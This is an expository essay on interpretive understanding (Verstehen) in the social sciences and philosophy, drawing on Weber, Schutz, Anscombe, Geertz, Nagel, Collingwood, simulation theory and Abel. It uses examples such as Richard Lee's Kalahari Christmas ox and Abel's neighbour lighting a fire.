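# Interpretive understanding: how well an observer can grasp what an agent means by its actions

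## What it means to understand an action from the agent's point of view

Interpretive understanding means grasping an action through the meaning it has for the person who performs it. Social scientists often use the German word for it, *Verstehen*, because German historians and philosophers developed the idea in the nineteenth century and German sociologists adopted it early in the twentieth. Observers need this understanding because they can see what people do and hear what they say, but may not share or even suspect their reasons. To explain why somebody did something, an observer has to infer the reasons from the behaviour and then needs some way to check whether the inference is right.

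In *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari*, the anthropologist Richard Lee (1969) describes a mistake of this kind that he made himself and that lasted ten days. He was studying how the !Kung, hunter-gatherers who call themselves Ju/'hoansi, found their food. To thank them for a year's help, he bought the largest ox he could find. It weighed about 1,200 pounds, which he calculated would give each of the 150 people he expected at least four pounds of meat. One after another they told him that it was a bag of bones, and a cattle owner from a neighbouring people privately said the same. An old man known for his fierceness warned that so little meat would start a fight. Lee looked for a second animal but found none. On Christmas morning the first cuts into the breast went through some two inches of fat. When Lee protested, the butchers rolled on the ground laughing and kept calling the ox worthless,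 and everyone then ate it for two days.

Lee tried several explanations. At first he thought he had bought a bad ox and that people were dismayed. His wife wondered whether somebody had a better one to sell. He briefly suspected that Tomazo, one of his most reliable informants, was earning a commission on a cow he had recommended, until he learned that the cow's owner did not want to sell. After the butchering he decided that the whole thing had been a somewhat malicious joke. Several days later he asked. Hakekgose, a Tswana man who had grown up among the Ju/'hoansi, told him that they talk this way about every kill, to each other as much as to outsiders. Tomazo explained that a young man who kills much meat comes to think of himself as a chief and of everyone else as his servants, so the others call his meat worthless to "cool his heart and make him gentle".

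An onlooker with a recording of every conversation at the water hole could still have misunderstood why people called the ox thin. Lee understood the words, but he didn't know the custom they belonged to or the purpose people saw in it. Butchering the ox showed whether it was thin, but to learn why people had said so, he needed their answers and some knowledge of how they treated other kills.

### From Dilthey to Weber

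The historian Johann Gustav Droysen had already contrasted understanding, as the method of history, with the explanation that natural scientists seek. The philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) gave the contrast its best-known form in an 1894 essay criticizing the psychology of his day. The essay, translated into English as *Ideas Concerning a Descriptive and Analytic Psychology* (Dilthey, 1977), defines an explanatory science as one that brings a whole domain of experience under a causal system with a limited number of well-determined elements. The model was atomic physics, and psychologists such as Herbart, Spencer and Taine hoped to explain the mind in the same way, by simple components and the laws that combine them.

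Dilthey thought it was a mistake to start by assembling mental life from hypothetical elements, because a person's thoughts, feelings and aims are already connected in experience. He held that explaining takes only the intellect, whereas we understand "through the cooperation of all the powers of the mind activated by apprehension" (translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey*, 2008). Later readers have often made the contrast sharper than he did. When the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus objected that Dilthey also relied on hypotheses, Dilthey replied that he had only wanted to keep them out of psychology's foundations. By 1900, according to the same encyclopedia, he held that we can know other people only from the outside, through their words, gestures and deeds. He also wrote of re-living another person's experience, but thought this had to begin from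 those outward signs.

Dilthey's distinction leaves open which behaviour calls for understanding and when an attempt to understand it has succeeded. The sociologist Max Weber took up both problems in *Definition of Sociology*, the opening of his *Economy and Society* (1921). He counts human behaviour as action "when and insofar as the acting individual attaches a subjective meaning to it". Action may be visible or purely inward, and it includes deliberately holding back. It is social action if its meaning takes account of how others behave, as the insults over the ox did. Subjective meaning is what the agent takes the action and its purpose to be, rightly or wrongly.

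Weber thought that agents are usually only half-conscious of what their actions mean, and that much customary behaviour sits on the border between action and mere reaction. A hunter who joins in the grumbling over a carcass may never have put Tomazo's reason into words. Some events that greatly affect human affairs have no such meaning. Weber's example is the North Sea flood that created the Dollart, a gulf on the Dutch coast, and that may have set off important migrations. A historian has to treat the flood as a condition of what people did, but cannot understand it from an agent's point of view.

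### Seeing the act and knowing the motive

Weber distinguishes two kinds of understanding. The first, which he calls direct understanding, is what someone has when they watch a man swing an axe at a log and understand that he is chopping wood. People also understand directly that somebody is reaching for a door knob to shut the door, that a red-faced man who shouts is angry, or what "2 × 2 = 4" means when they read it. Talcott Parsons, the American sociologist who edited Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), which includes a translation of the same text, explains in a note that understanding is direct when the observer can get the meaning from the act itself, without any facts about its wider setting.

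Explanatory understanding consists in knowing the motive, so it needs those further facts. The woodcutter may be working for a wage, cutting firewood for his own stove, enjoying the exercise or, Weber adds, working off a fit of rage. A person who aims a gun may be obeying an order as a member of a firing squad, fighting an enemy in battle or taking revenge. In each case the observer understands the act by fitting it into a larger sequence, much as someone understands why a colleague has written "2 × 2 = 4" on learning that she is balancing a ledger.

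An observer can't tell from the swing of the axe whether a man is chopping wood for wages or to heat his house. The observer could find out who owns the wood and whether anyone pays the man, or wait to see whether he stops when the shed is full. Even then his motive may be unclear, since a hired man can also be furious. Weber warns that conduct that looks the same from outside can have opposite motives, and that people often act under conflicting impulses whose relative strength nobody can estimate even roughly.

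Weber's examples make direct understanding look easier than it is. He includes spoken words among the things people understand directly. Lee understood the sentence that the ox was "thin to the point of death", but he took it for a complaint when the speakers were delivering an obligatory insult. Chopping wood seems easy to understand because the observer is already familiar with the practice. An observer who lacks that familiarity can mistake what an act is, even before he considers its motive.

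### Two tests of an interpretation

Weber sets two separate requirements for an explanation of why people act as they do. It must have what he calls adequacy on the level of meaning, which requires that the motive and the conduct fit together as a recognisable whole by our habitual ways of thinking and feeling, so that the motive seems a sufficient ground for the conduct. It must also be causally adequate, which means that experience gives us reason to expect, with some probability, that the conduct will actually follow. Parsons observes in his notes to Weber that this probability is a matter of degree and usually cannot be stated as a number.

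In arithmetic, a sum has one correct solution under the current rules of calculation, and anyone who knows the rules can see why a person would write it down. But a teacher who knew only the rules would predict the class's marks badly, despite understanding every right answer. To know how often people write the correct solution, Weber says, one needs established generalisations about performance, including the mistakes and confusions people typically fall into.

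Lee's ox illustrates both a plausible motive that fails as a causal explanation and a regularity that lacks an intelligible motive. "They call the ox thin because it is thin, and they are afraid of going hungry" makes good sense as a motive. But the ox was fat, and Hakekgose said that people call any kill thin, whatever its condition, so thinness does not explain the insults. If Lee had known only the rule that people disparage any animal someone brings down, he could have predicted the insults fairly well, but he would not have understood them. Even after Hakekgose and others told him of the custom, he still asked why anyone would insult a man who was about to feed their children. Weber writes that without an intelligible motive, even an exact regularity remains "an incomprehensible statistical probability".

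Tomazo's explanation does better on both counts. It makes the insults intelligible and fits the reports about successful hunters, but it is less secure than it first seems. Hakekgose also told Lee that his companions laugh at him for the rest of the day when he misses, and a man who has missed has no success to be proud of. /gaugo, who had been among the loudest critics of the ox, gave a lighter reason: "We always like to fool people about that." Humbling proud hunters may therefore be one motive among several, and an observer cannot tell from a few conversations how much of the practice it explains.

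Weber addresses this sort of doubt by comparing cases. The researcher collects as many cases as possible that differ only in the motive in question, and checks whether the conduct differs too. For the Ju/'hoansi, that might mean checking whether boastful hunters get rougher treatment than modest ones. Weber concedes that only a few cases allow anything as exact as an experiment. Often the historian can only do an "imaginary experiment", which means imagining that the person lacked the motive and working out what they would probably have done. Weber calls this method dangerous and uncertain.

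How well an interpretation can be confirmed depends a good deal on the evidence available. Weber's favourite example of success is Gresham's Law in economics. If two coins have the same legal value but one contains more precious metal, people spend the poorer coin and keep the better one. The motive is obvious, and statistics confirm that undervalued coins do disappear from circulation. His contrasting example is the historian Eduard Meyer's theory that the Greek victories over Persia at Marathon, Salamis and Plataea gave Greek, and hence Western, civilisation its character. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Persia had won those battles. The nearest check is how the Persians behaved where they did win, in Jerusalem, Egypt and Asia Minor, but Weber thought this check unsatisfactory in some respects, so much of the theory's support has to come from its plausibility.

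The test of meaning has a weakness that comparison does not fix. Interpreters judge whether an account "makes sense" by their own habits of thought. The thin-ox story satisfied Lee because it matched what he would have meant by such complaints. An observer from a very different background may find a false account natural and the true one baffling, and the feeling of having understood is then poor evidence that the account is true. Weber saw at least part of this problem when he noted that the clarity of an interpretation is no reliable guide to how likely people are to act that way.

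### The ideal type, and the place of causes

To make comparison easier, Weber recommends constructing an ideal type, a simplified course of action in which the motive is completely clear. "Ideal" here means pure, not desirable. To explain the war of 1866 between Prussia and Austria, the historian works out how the two commanders, Moltke and Benedek, would each have acted with full knowledge of his own position and his opponent's. The historian then compares this with what they did and looks for the causes of the difference, such as bad information, errors of strategy or personal temperament. An analyst can study a stock-exchange panic similarly, by first asking what traders would have done if emotion had not influenced them. Weber compares the method to a physicist's calculation for a perfect vacuum. He denies that it commits anyone to the belief that people mostly act rationally, but admits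 that researchers do mistakenly give rationalistic interpretations where they don't fit.

Weber treats Verstehen as part of causal explanation, although it is commonly seen as a humane alternative to it. In his opening sentence, sociology seeks interpretive understanding of social action "in order thereby to arrive at a causal explanation of ...". In the translation in *The Max Weber Dictionary*, sociology concerns itself with understanding "and thereby with a causal explanation". The causal account is the goal in the first version and comes with understanding in the second, but sociology needs it in both. For Weber, a motive is part of what brings an action about, so saying that the woodcutter works for a wage implies something about what he would probably do if the wage stopped.

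Weber says that biologists can only observe how cells function and generalise from it, whereas students of human action can also grasp what individuals mean by their actions. He thought, however, that this further knowledge is more hypothetical and fragmentary than the results of outside observation. Even the clearest interpretation is only a "peculiarly plausible hypothesis" until someone has checked it against the course of events.

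Lee ends his story with one of these. He was the only source of tobacco in a thousand square miles, and he had sometimes withheld it from people who would not cooperate. He came to believe that the Ju/'hoansi had been telling him that no gift is wholly generous and that one ox did not make up for a year of calculated giving. His reading is persuasive, and he presents it as his own ("As I read it"). None of the people he reports questioning had given him this explanation, and Hakekgose had told him that they talk that way to everyone.

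## What the meaning of an action can consist of

Weber's phrase "subjective meaning" can refer to at least five things. The first is the description under which the agent intends the act, such as "pumping water". The second is the agent's reason, or the purpose of the act. The third is the motive or history, meaning the circumstances that led the agent to adopt that purpose. The fourth is the act's public significance, or what it counts as under a group's shared conventions. The fifth is how performing the act feels to the agent. An observer can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Lee, for example, understood the words about his ox but not what such talk counts as among the Ju/'hoansi.

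### One act under several descriptions

The standard treatment of intended descriptions is the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which she imagines a man moving his arm up and down at a pump to refill a house's water supply. Somebody has poisoned the water. Philosophy Talk's *Philosopher of Action*, an introduction to her work, gives four descriptions of what he is doing: putting water in a well, supplying the house, poisoning people and, since the people in the house are Nazis, killing Nazis. He is also contracting his arm muscles, and perhaps tapping out a rhythm with the handle. All of these descriptions are true of the same behaviour, but he may intend only some of them.

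What the man at the pump intends depends partly on what he knows. In another of Anscombe's examples, described in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention*, a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's plank or that the saw is squeaking. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action, but he doesn't intend to saw Smith's plank. Similarly, if nobody has told the man at the pump about the poison, he is poisoning the household without intending to. A detective who traces the deaths to the pump has found out what the man did but may wrongly conclude that he meant to do it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* makes the same point with Oedipus, who in a single act struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally.

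Anscombe finds the intended descriptions of an action by asking "Why?". The man says he is moving his arm because he is pumping water, and pumping water because he is replenishing the house supply. If he is in on the plot, he may add that he is poisoning the people who live there. Each answer describes the same movement more broadly, so it is easy to confuse the description of an act with the reason for it. The two differ when an answer refers to something that has not happened yet. If he says that a better government will take over once these people are dead, he has given a purpose, but "installing a government" does not describe what he is doing at the pump. If he hadn't noticed the rhythm he was tapping out until somebody asked about it, he was not doing so intentionally.

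She also holds that a man cannot claim to do one thing in order to bring about another if he accepts that the first will not bring about the second. Suppose someone convinces the man at the pump that the household drinks only bottled water. If he was pumping to kill them, he now has to stop or find a different reason for going on. An observer can test for a purpose this way, though a man who keeps pumping may not believe what he has heard.

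### Purposes and the history behind them

Weber used the word "motive" both for the woodcutter's wage and for his fit of rage. Alfred Schutz (1899–1959), a Viennese banker and philosopher who tried to put Weber's sociology on firmer foundations, divided motives into two kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Schutz* explains that a person who plans an action imagines it as already completed, in the future perfect tense, as in "by tonight I shall have filled the cistern." That imagined result is the "in-order-to" motive. The "because" motives are the past circumstances that influenced the decision to act. The man at the pump might be working in order to kill the household, because its members once had his brother shot.

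An agent is in a better position to report his in-order-to motives than his because motives, though he can be mistaken about either. While he acts, he has his project in view, so he can say what he is trying to do. To say what made him want to do it, he has to look back and interpret himself much as an outsider would.

The word "because" does not reliably show whether an explanation names something the agent was trying to bring about or something that was already so when he decided, so an observer has to ask which it is. In *An Action-Plan Interpretation of Purposive Explanations of Actions*, Alston notes that "he got up early because he wanted to get some yard work done" gives essentially the same information as "he got up early in order to get some yard work done". The word "motive" is no clearer. Criminal lawyers treat intention as essential to liability and usually treat motive as marginal,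 which Güver (2024) considers a mistake in *The Unity of Motive*. Güver defines motives as the desires whose satisfaction would complete what the agent set out to do. On that definition a motive is a purpose, so the brother's death would not itself be a motive.

Observers often go wrong by inferring the purpose of an act from its result. An act may have consequences that nobody foresaw, and the agent may have changed the plan halfway. A business decision can look foolish to someone who knows how the market moved, though it was sensible given the information the owner had at the time. An observer can also know the history and still get the purpose wrong. Somebody who has heard about the brother may assume that the man is taking revenge, when the man doesn't know who lives in the house and is pumping for a day's pay.

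Schutz (1954), in *Concept and Theory Formation in the Social Sciences*, says that, strictly speaking, "the actor and he alone knows what he does", why he does it, and when his action starts and ends. A stranger who sees a woman buy a stamp cannot tell whether that is the whole errand or an early step in ordering a book, because only her project joins the steps into one action. Schutz still thought that we can understand other people well enough for practical life. We seldom grasp their purposes in all their individuality, but mostly understand them as typical ones. For example, someone in New York can usually get a letter to Chicago by relying on the typical motives of postal workers he will never meet.

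### What an act counts as

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle devised an example of public significance that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous. In the version in *Thick Description* (Geertz, 1973), two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to signal to a friend. A camera would record the same movement in both. The second boy's movement counts as a wink because he makes it deliberately, to send a particular message to a particular person, in a code they both know and without the others noticing. Where such a code exists, making that movement on purpose is winking, so the boy does not perform a second act in addition to the movement.

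Ryle then adds a third boy, who imitates the wink to make fun of it and may practise at home in front of a mirror. The original winker may also have been faking, to make onlookers believe in a conspiracy that didn't exist. An onlooker who falls for it is right about the wink's public significance, as a conspiratorial signal, but wrong about the reason for it. Schutz imagines a film of a tribal pageant that could be a war dance, a barter trade or the reception of a friendly ambassador. The film would be accurate, but a viewer couldn't tell from it which of the three it showed.

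Geertz argues that this kind of significance is public, not in anybody's head. A person needs to know how to wink in order to wink, but that knowledge is not the wink, just as a Beethoven quartet is neither its score nor the skill of its players. An agent can therefore be wrong about what his own act counts as. A visitor may make a gesture he intends as friendly but the people around him recognise as an insult. Schutz notes that Weber was interested in what an action means to the actor, rather than to a partner or a neutral observer. So public significance is part of the agent's own meaning only when the agent knows the convention and relies on it. The boy with the twitch meant nothing by it, even if his friend interprets it as a wink.

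Geertz also describes an incident in Morocco in 1912, which an informant recounted to him in 1968. Robbers from a rebellious Berber tribe had attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his guests. Under a traditional trade pact, which the French had officially abolished, Cohen could claim four or five times the value of what he had lost. He went with a friendly sheikh and some armed men and seized the robbers' flock. The robbers' tribe rode out ready to fight, but when they saw who had taken the sheep, they understood the seizure as a claim for damages. After long talks, they agreed to pay five hundred sheep. Cohen drove the sheep home past the French fort and told the soldiers they were his compensation. The French did not believe him, accused him of spying for the rebels, jailed him and took the sheep.

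The robbers' tribe had more reason than the French to treat the raid as an attack, yet they understood it correctly because they knew about the pact. The French misread it even though Cohen had explained it to them. The story may have become neater over more than fifty years of retelling, but the mistake is an ordinary one. The French saw a man arrive with a great many sheep from people they were fighting, and they could think of only one way he might have got them.

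### What it is like to act

The fifth sense, how an action feels to the person performing it, raises a harder question because an outside observer may not be able to grasp it at all. The best-known argument on the subject is in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), which argues against theories that reduce the mind to physical processes or to the causal roles of mental states.

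His first premise is that experience has a subjective character. He says an organism is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. A description of what its mental states do leaves this out, because the same description could apply to a robot that behaved like a person and felt nothing. He concedes in a note that such a robot may be impossible, but says nobody could discover this just by analysing the concept of experience.

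The second premise is that only someone who can take up an experience's point of view can form a proper conception of its subjective character. Most bats find their way by sonar, judging distance, size, shape, motion and texture from the echoes of their high-pitched shrieks, and this works unlike any human sense. Nagel can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. But he wants to know what it is like for the bat, and at best he is imagining what it would be like for *him* to behave like one. Adding to his own experience or subtracting from it doesn't help, since his own experience is all he has to work with.

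According to the third premise, objective description progresses by leaving particular points of view behind. A Martian scientist without eyes could understand lightning as a physical event, because lightning is more than the way it looks to us. But if we take away the bat's point of view, it is hard to say what would remain of what it is like to be a bat. Relying less on any point of view therefore brings a description closer to the nature of lightning but further from the nature of an experience. Nagel concludes that nobody yet has any idea how a physical theory could account for experience. He does not conclude that physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states, is false.

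Nagel himself raises an objection to the second premise. Some blind people detect nearby objects from the echoes of tongue clicks or cane taps, and someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like. Nagel accepts this, but replies that a rough grasp of the bat's point of view gives only a rough conception of its experience. With this reply he keeps the premise, but the barrier becomes a matter of degree.

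Materialists also object that people may have two ways of thinking about a single brain process, one from having it and one from studying it, and that our failure to see how the two are connected may be a fact about our concepts. This objection counts against anyone who takes Nagel's argument to refute physicalism, but not against his official conclusion. He allows that we could have evidence that experiences are physical without understanding how they could be, just as someone who locks a caterpillar in a safe and later finds a butterfly has reason to think they are the same creature. In the preface to a fiftieth-anniversary edition of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (2024) says that philosophers still do not agree, and that he believes the physical sciences describe the natural order incompletely.

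The third premise may also be too strong. At the end of the 1974 paper, Nagel proposes an "objective phenomenology", a set of concepts that would convey something of an experience to beings who cannot have it. These concepts might be used to explain the structure of visual perception to a person blind from birth. He expected them to leave something out, but if they worked even in part, some of the subjective character of experience could be described from outside.

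Nagel says that a point of view is a type that many individuals can share, so experience is not private to the person who has it. He says one person can say what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough. This gets harder the more they differ, even when both are human. For example, he does not think he can grasp the experience of somebody deaf and blind from birth.

Nagel's argument concerns only the last of the five things that an action's meaning can refer to. He thinks that beliefs and desires could be ascribed even to a robot that felt nothing, so his premises don't make purposes unknowable. A zoologist who doesn't know how an echo seemed to a bat can still establish that the bat turned to catch a moth. Nagel also thinks we can say that bats feel some version of hunger or fear. The question of why an agent acts overlaps with the question of what its experience is like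 when the reason is itself an experience, as when a woman eats a fruit for its taste. Someone who has never tried the fruit can still know why she eats it and predict that she will take another, but have little idea what she is enjoying.

### Concepts built on other people's concepts

Schutz was replying to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who had objected that we can know that other people have certain experiences, and predict what they will do, without undergoing those experiences ourselves. Schutz agreed, and denied that Weber had ever required us to undergo them. For Schutz, Verstehen is first of all the ordinary way people make sense of one another. People learn it, and others can check the results. For example, a jury that decides whether a killing was intentional follows rules of evidence, and an appeal court can review its verdict.

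He thought social science differs from physics in what it describes. The natural world means nothing to the molecules in it, but people have already sorted their world into gifts, debts, insults and crimes before a social scientist arrives, and they act on those concepts. The scientist's concepts are therefore "constructs of the second degree", built on those of the participants. "A custom that keeps successful hunters humble" is a second-degree construct, and it makes no sense without the Ju/'hoansi's own ideas of what an insult is and what a proud hunter is like. Participants can build such constructs too, as Geertz observes, and Tomazo did so when he explained the custom to Lee.

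Schutz describes how a scientist gets from observation to theory. She observes what people do and constructs a typical course of action from it. Then she imagines an actor, a puppet whose consciousness contains only the motives and knowledge that the course of action requires. She changes the puppet's circumstances, keeps its motives fixed and works out what it would do. For example, she might compare how much of the same product a firm would make in unregulated competition and in a cartel.

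A scientist could give the puppet in her model any motives she liked, so Schutz imposes two requirements. The model must be logically consistent, and it must satisfy his "postulate of adequacy", which requires that if a real person acted as the model indicates, that person and the people around him would understand the act in everyday terms. An economist can state a law in equations, but it must be possible to trace the equations back to actions and reasons that a buyer or seller would recognise as plausible.

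The postulate requires only that participants could understand an explanation, and they can understand many false ones, so it rules out less than it seems to. Lee's mistaken first theory about the ox would have passed, since the Ju/'hoansi would have had no trouble understanding a complaint about thin meat. A researcher could use a stricter test by asking participants whether the explanation is true of them, but they may be mistaken about themselves.

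Eberle (2014), in *Methodological Implications of Phenomenological Life-World Analysis*, calls the postulate loosely formulated and proposes a stricter version that researchers could use to judge actual studies. Eberle also says that Schutz rejected Weber's requirement of causal adequacy for models of social action and kept only adequacy of meaning. The Stanford encyclopedia, by contrast, says that social scientists test their models for both. If Eberle is right, a model could meet Schutz's standard and still describe a motive that nobody acted on, so Weber's comparison of cases would still be necessary.

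### A guest takes off her shoes

Suppose a woman arrives for dinner at a colleague's flat and takes off her shoes in the hall. She is also showing a hole in her sock and blocking the doorway. Her host can find out which of these she intends by asking what she is doing or by mentioning the hole. If the hole surprises her, she was not showing it on purpose.

A guest who takes off her shoes may want to keep the carpet clean or to rest her feet. To find out which, her host could tell her that the carpet is going to the dump in the morning. If she puts her shoes back on, she was probably thinking of the carpet. If she leaves them off, she more likely wanted to rest her feet, though she may just not want to bend down again. Asking her would be quicker, and would be enough unless she had a reason to give a polite answer instead of the true one.

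The history behind the reason is harder to establish. Perhaps everyone in her family took their shoes off at the door, or perhaps she once ruined a friend's rug. Her relatives or the friend could confirm that these things happened. To learn whether they gave her the reason, an observer would have to compare her with people whose upbringing was similar except in this respect, and even that would give only a probability.

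The host and the other guests can judge the public significance better than she can. Bare feet are a courtesy in some households and a little too familiar in others. An observer could find out which by watching how people treat a visitor who keeps his shoes on. Whether *she* means it as a courtesy is a separate question, and depends on whether she knows the custom of the house.

The action's meaning can also include what it was like for her, perhaps the relief of taking off tight shoes and the cold of the tiles. The main evidence is her own report, which anyone who has worn tight shoes can understand. That is enough to establish what kind of feeling it was, but neither she nor the host can directly check how closely it resembled what the host would have felt.

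## Imagining oneself in the agent's place

Lee misread the talk about his ox because he asked himself, without noticing, what he would have meant by such words. Most people start this way when they try to understand someone else. Several philosophers have argued that understanding an action consists in reproducing the agent's thinking in one's own mind. Psychologists have since tested whether people who deliberately imagine being someone else judge that person more accurately.

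### Re-living and re-enactment

Dilthey thought that understanding reaches its highest form when we re-live what another person went through. In his example, a modern reader may hardly be capable of Martin Luther's religious turmoil in his own life, but he can experience something of it in imagination by following Luther's letters and writings through the events of the time. Don Martindale's encyclopedia article *Verstehen* describes this as moving from the meanings in one's own experience, through empathy, to the experience of others. Dilthey probably did not expect the re-lived experience to be an exact copy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held in his work on poetry that even our own mental images never return unchanged, any more than the same leaf grows back on a tree the next spring.

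In *The Idea of History* (1946), the English philosopher and archaeologist R. G. Collingwood (1889–1943) distinguished the outside of an event, such as Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon with his troops, from its inside, in this case Caesar's defiance of republican law. The historian reaches the inside by re-enactment, which means thinking the agent's thought again. To understand an emperor's edict, for example, he has to see the situation as the emperor saw it, as well as knowing what the Latin words mean. He works out the alternatives and the reasons for and against each, and so goes through the reasoning that led to the edict. He does this critically, using his own knowledge, and may decide that the emperor reasoned badly.

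Collingwood excluded sensations and feelings from re-enactment. Nobody can recover the cold of the river on Caesar's legs, because it was part of the flow of Caesar's experience and ended with it. He thought arguments were different, because someone who follows Euclid's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal is thinking the same thought as Euclid, not just a similar one. This is more convincing for geometry than for politics, where a decision depends on many other things the agent believed. But because re-enactment aims at the agent's reasons, Nagel's doubts about grasping what it is like to be a bat do not count against it.

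Weber thought that putting oneself in the agent's place was a great help to understanding but not essential. He repeated an existing saying, "One need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar". A historian can recognise ambition stronger than any he has felt and work out how it affected the agent's choice of means.

### How simulation is supposed to work

Collingwood was recommending a method to historians. In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal, working independently, proposed that everyone uses something similar to understand other people. Gordon called the process simulation and Heal called it replication. Alvin Goldman soon became another leading defender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk psychology as mental simulation* (2017) gives the central claim that we typically work out what others think by simulating their mental states in our own mind.

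In Goldman's version, the observer pretends to have the agent's beliefs and aims, reasons from them as he would from his own, and attributes the result to the agent instead of acting on it. Goldman illustrates this with a story by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and left only five minutes before they arrived. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people which man would be more upset, 96 per cent said Mr Tees. Hardly any of them can have had a rule about missed flights ready, so it seems more likely that they imagined being each man and noticed which was worse.

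The rival view, which philosophers call the "theory" theory, is that we understand people by applying general knowledge of psychology, much of which we could not put into words. On this view people know, at least tacitly, that missing something narrowly is more upsetting than missing it by a lot, and they deduce that Mr Tees will be more upset. A being that had never regretted anything could reach the same answer from a good enough manual. The simulating observer needs far less general information about what makes people tick, because we "just do the ticking for them," as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* puts it.

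Defenders of simulation disagree about how much self-knowledge it takes. Goldman holds that the observer must already be able to recognise his own mental states, which he then carries over to the other person. Gordon and Heal think of the process differently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For Gordon, the observer recentres himself on the other person's situation and thinks about the world from there, without needing to look inward first.

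All three steps can go wrong. In *Be Mindwise* (2014), the psychologist Nicholas Epley describes giving his wife what he believed was the best present in Chicago, a day as an animal handler at the Shedd Aquarium. She adored dolphins and loved the aquarium, and when he imagined having those two preferences, no present seemed better. She returned it because she had given birth two months earlier, was exhausted, and did not want to squeeze into a wetsuit and hold stinky fish. Epley knew about the baby but had left it out of what he imagined. An observer can also make the opposite mistake and include something that he knows but the agent doesn't.

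Even with the right inputs, the observer's reasoning may work differently from the agent's. A beginner who imagines being a chess grandmaster, and who sees the whole position, will still choose a beginner's move. Imagined states may also be weaker than real ones, so an observer who has just had lunch may underestimate how hard it is for a hungry person to refuse bread on principle.

The last step, attributing the result to the agent, is riskiest when the agent has already acted and the observer wants to know why. Simulation starts with beliefs and aims and ends with an action. An observer who has only the action must guess the beliefs and aims and check whether they would produce it, and several guesses may fit equally well. In Weber's example of a man chopping wood, the observer could arrive at the same action by imagining himself in need of wages or in a rage.

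In *Folk psychology* (1992, reprinted by Stich in 2011), Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols found none of Gordon's and Goldman's arguments convincing and called simulation theory "very implausible" on the evidence of the time. One of their arguments draws on a lottery that the psychologist Ellen Langer ran among office workers, with tickets at a dollar each. When she later offered to buy the tickets back, people who had picked their own wanted $8.67 on average, while those who had been handed one wanted $1.96. Stich and Nichols held that people who only hear about the experiment do not expect this difference. If these people were using their own decision-making to predict what the office workers would do, their predictions should show the same difference. They don't, so these people may be applying a false theory instead.

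Simulation theorists can answer that hearing about a lottery ticket is a poor substitute for choosing one, so the predictors were using the wrong inputs. This is a fair answer, but simulation theory will be hard to refute if its defenders can always blame the inputs. Some participants in the debate have settled on hybrid accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the psychologist Joseph Perner, who first argued against simulation and later defended a hybrid account.

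In *Rediscovering Empathy* (2006), the philosopher Karsten Stueber argues that we can't understand an agent's reasons without simulation. Whether something is a good reason for a person to act depends on everything else that person believes and wants. Rain is a reason to take an umbrella, unless you are only going to the car, the wind is too strong, or you want to get wet. Nobody could list all the exceptions in advance, so we notice which ones matter by thinking the question through as if it were ours. Stueber calls this re-enactive empathy and distinguishes it from basic empathy, the more immediate recognition that, for example, a face is angry. He accepts that observers need general knowledge to correct for differences in culture and character, and that they can still be wrong. His argument also depends on the agent reasoning more or less as we do, an assumption close to what philosophers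 call the principle of charity.

### Abel's neighbour

The best-known attack on this approach, *The Operation Called Verstehen* (1948) by the American sociologist Theodore Abel, predates simulation theory. Abel tried to state exactly what somebody does when he "understands" an action. In his example, the temperature drops suddenly to near freezing one April day. Abel sees his neighbour get up from his desk, chop some wood, carry it in, light a fire and sit down to work again. He concludes that the neighbour began to feel chilly and lit the fire to get warm.

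Abel had observed only the cold and what the neighbour did, and supplied the rest himself. He imagined what a drop in temperature does to a person and arrived at the feeling of being cold, then imagined what a fire is good for and arrived at the wish to be warm. He connected the two with what he calls a behaviour maxim, that people who feel cold will seek warmth, which he knew from his own life.

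He analyses a statistical finding in the same way. In a farming community, fewer people marry after a bad harvest. The connection makes sense as soon as we imagine losing income and being afraid to take on new commitments. But if more people had married after a bad harvest, we could have made just as much sense of that by imagining two families who could not manage separately and were glad to join their households.

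Abel concludes from this that an observer can understand only what his own experience equips him to understand. The observer also learns nothing new about people, because he is applying a maxim he already had. Above all, he has shown that cold could have led to the fire but has not confirmed that it did. The neighbour may be expecting a guest who likes to sit by a fire. To find out, Abel would have to ask the neighbour or see whether he lights fires on warm days too. Abel does allow that the operation relieves our puzzlement at unexpected behaviour and gives us hunches, some of which turn into hypotheses worth testing.

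Much of the later debate is about whether that is all. In *The Operation Called Verstehen* (1972), which borrows Abel's title, Thomas McCarthy treats Abel as the model of this kind of critic and complains that such analyses nearly always narrow the concept. He argues that researchers can test an interpretation much as they test other hypotheses. If they think a group's activity follows certain rules, they can predict what its members will do where the rules apply. If the prediction fails, the interpretation may be wrong or something may have interfered. It is also possible that the interpretation is correct and somebody broke the rule, which a physicist never has to consider. McCarthy therefore accepts Abel's demand for independent tests but argues that interpretations can meet it.

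Simulation theorists have a different objection to Abel, which concerns the maxim. Someone who simulates the neighbour doesn't need a rule about cold people, because he imagines sitting at that desk in that weather and finds that he wants a fire. If simulation works this way, he can learn something he didn't know before, as people may have done with Mr Crane and Mr Tees. The maxim would also be too crude to explain the neighbour's action as Abel intends. A person who feels cold may put on a jersey, go to bed, or sit shivering because firewood is expensive, and the observer has to think from the neighbour's position to see why this man would choose a fire.

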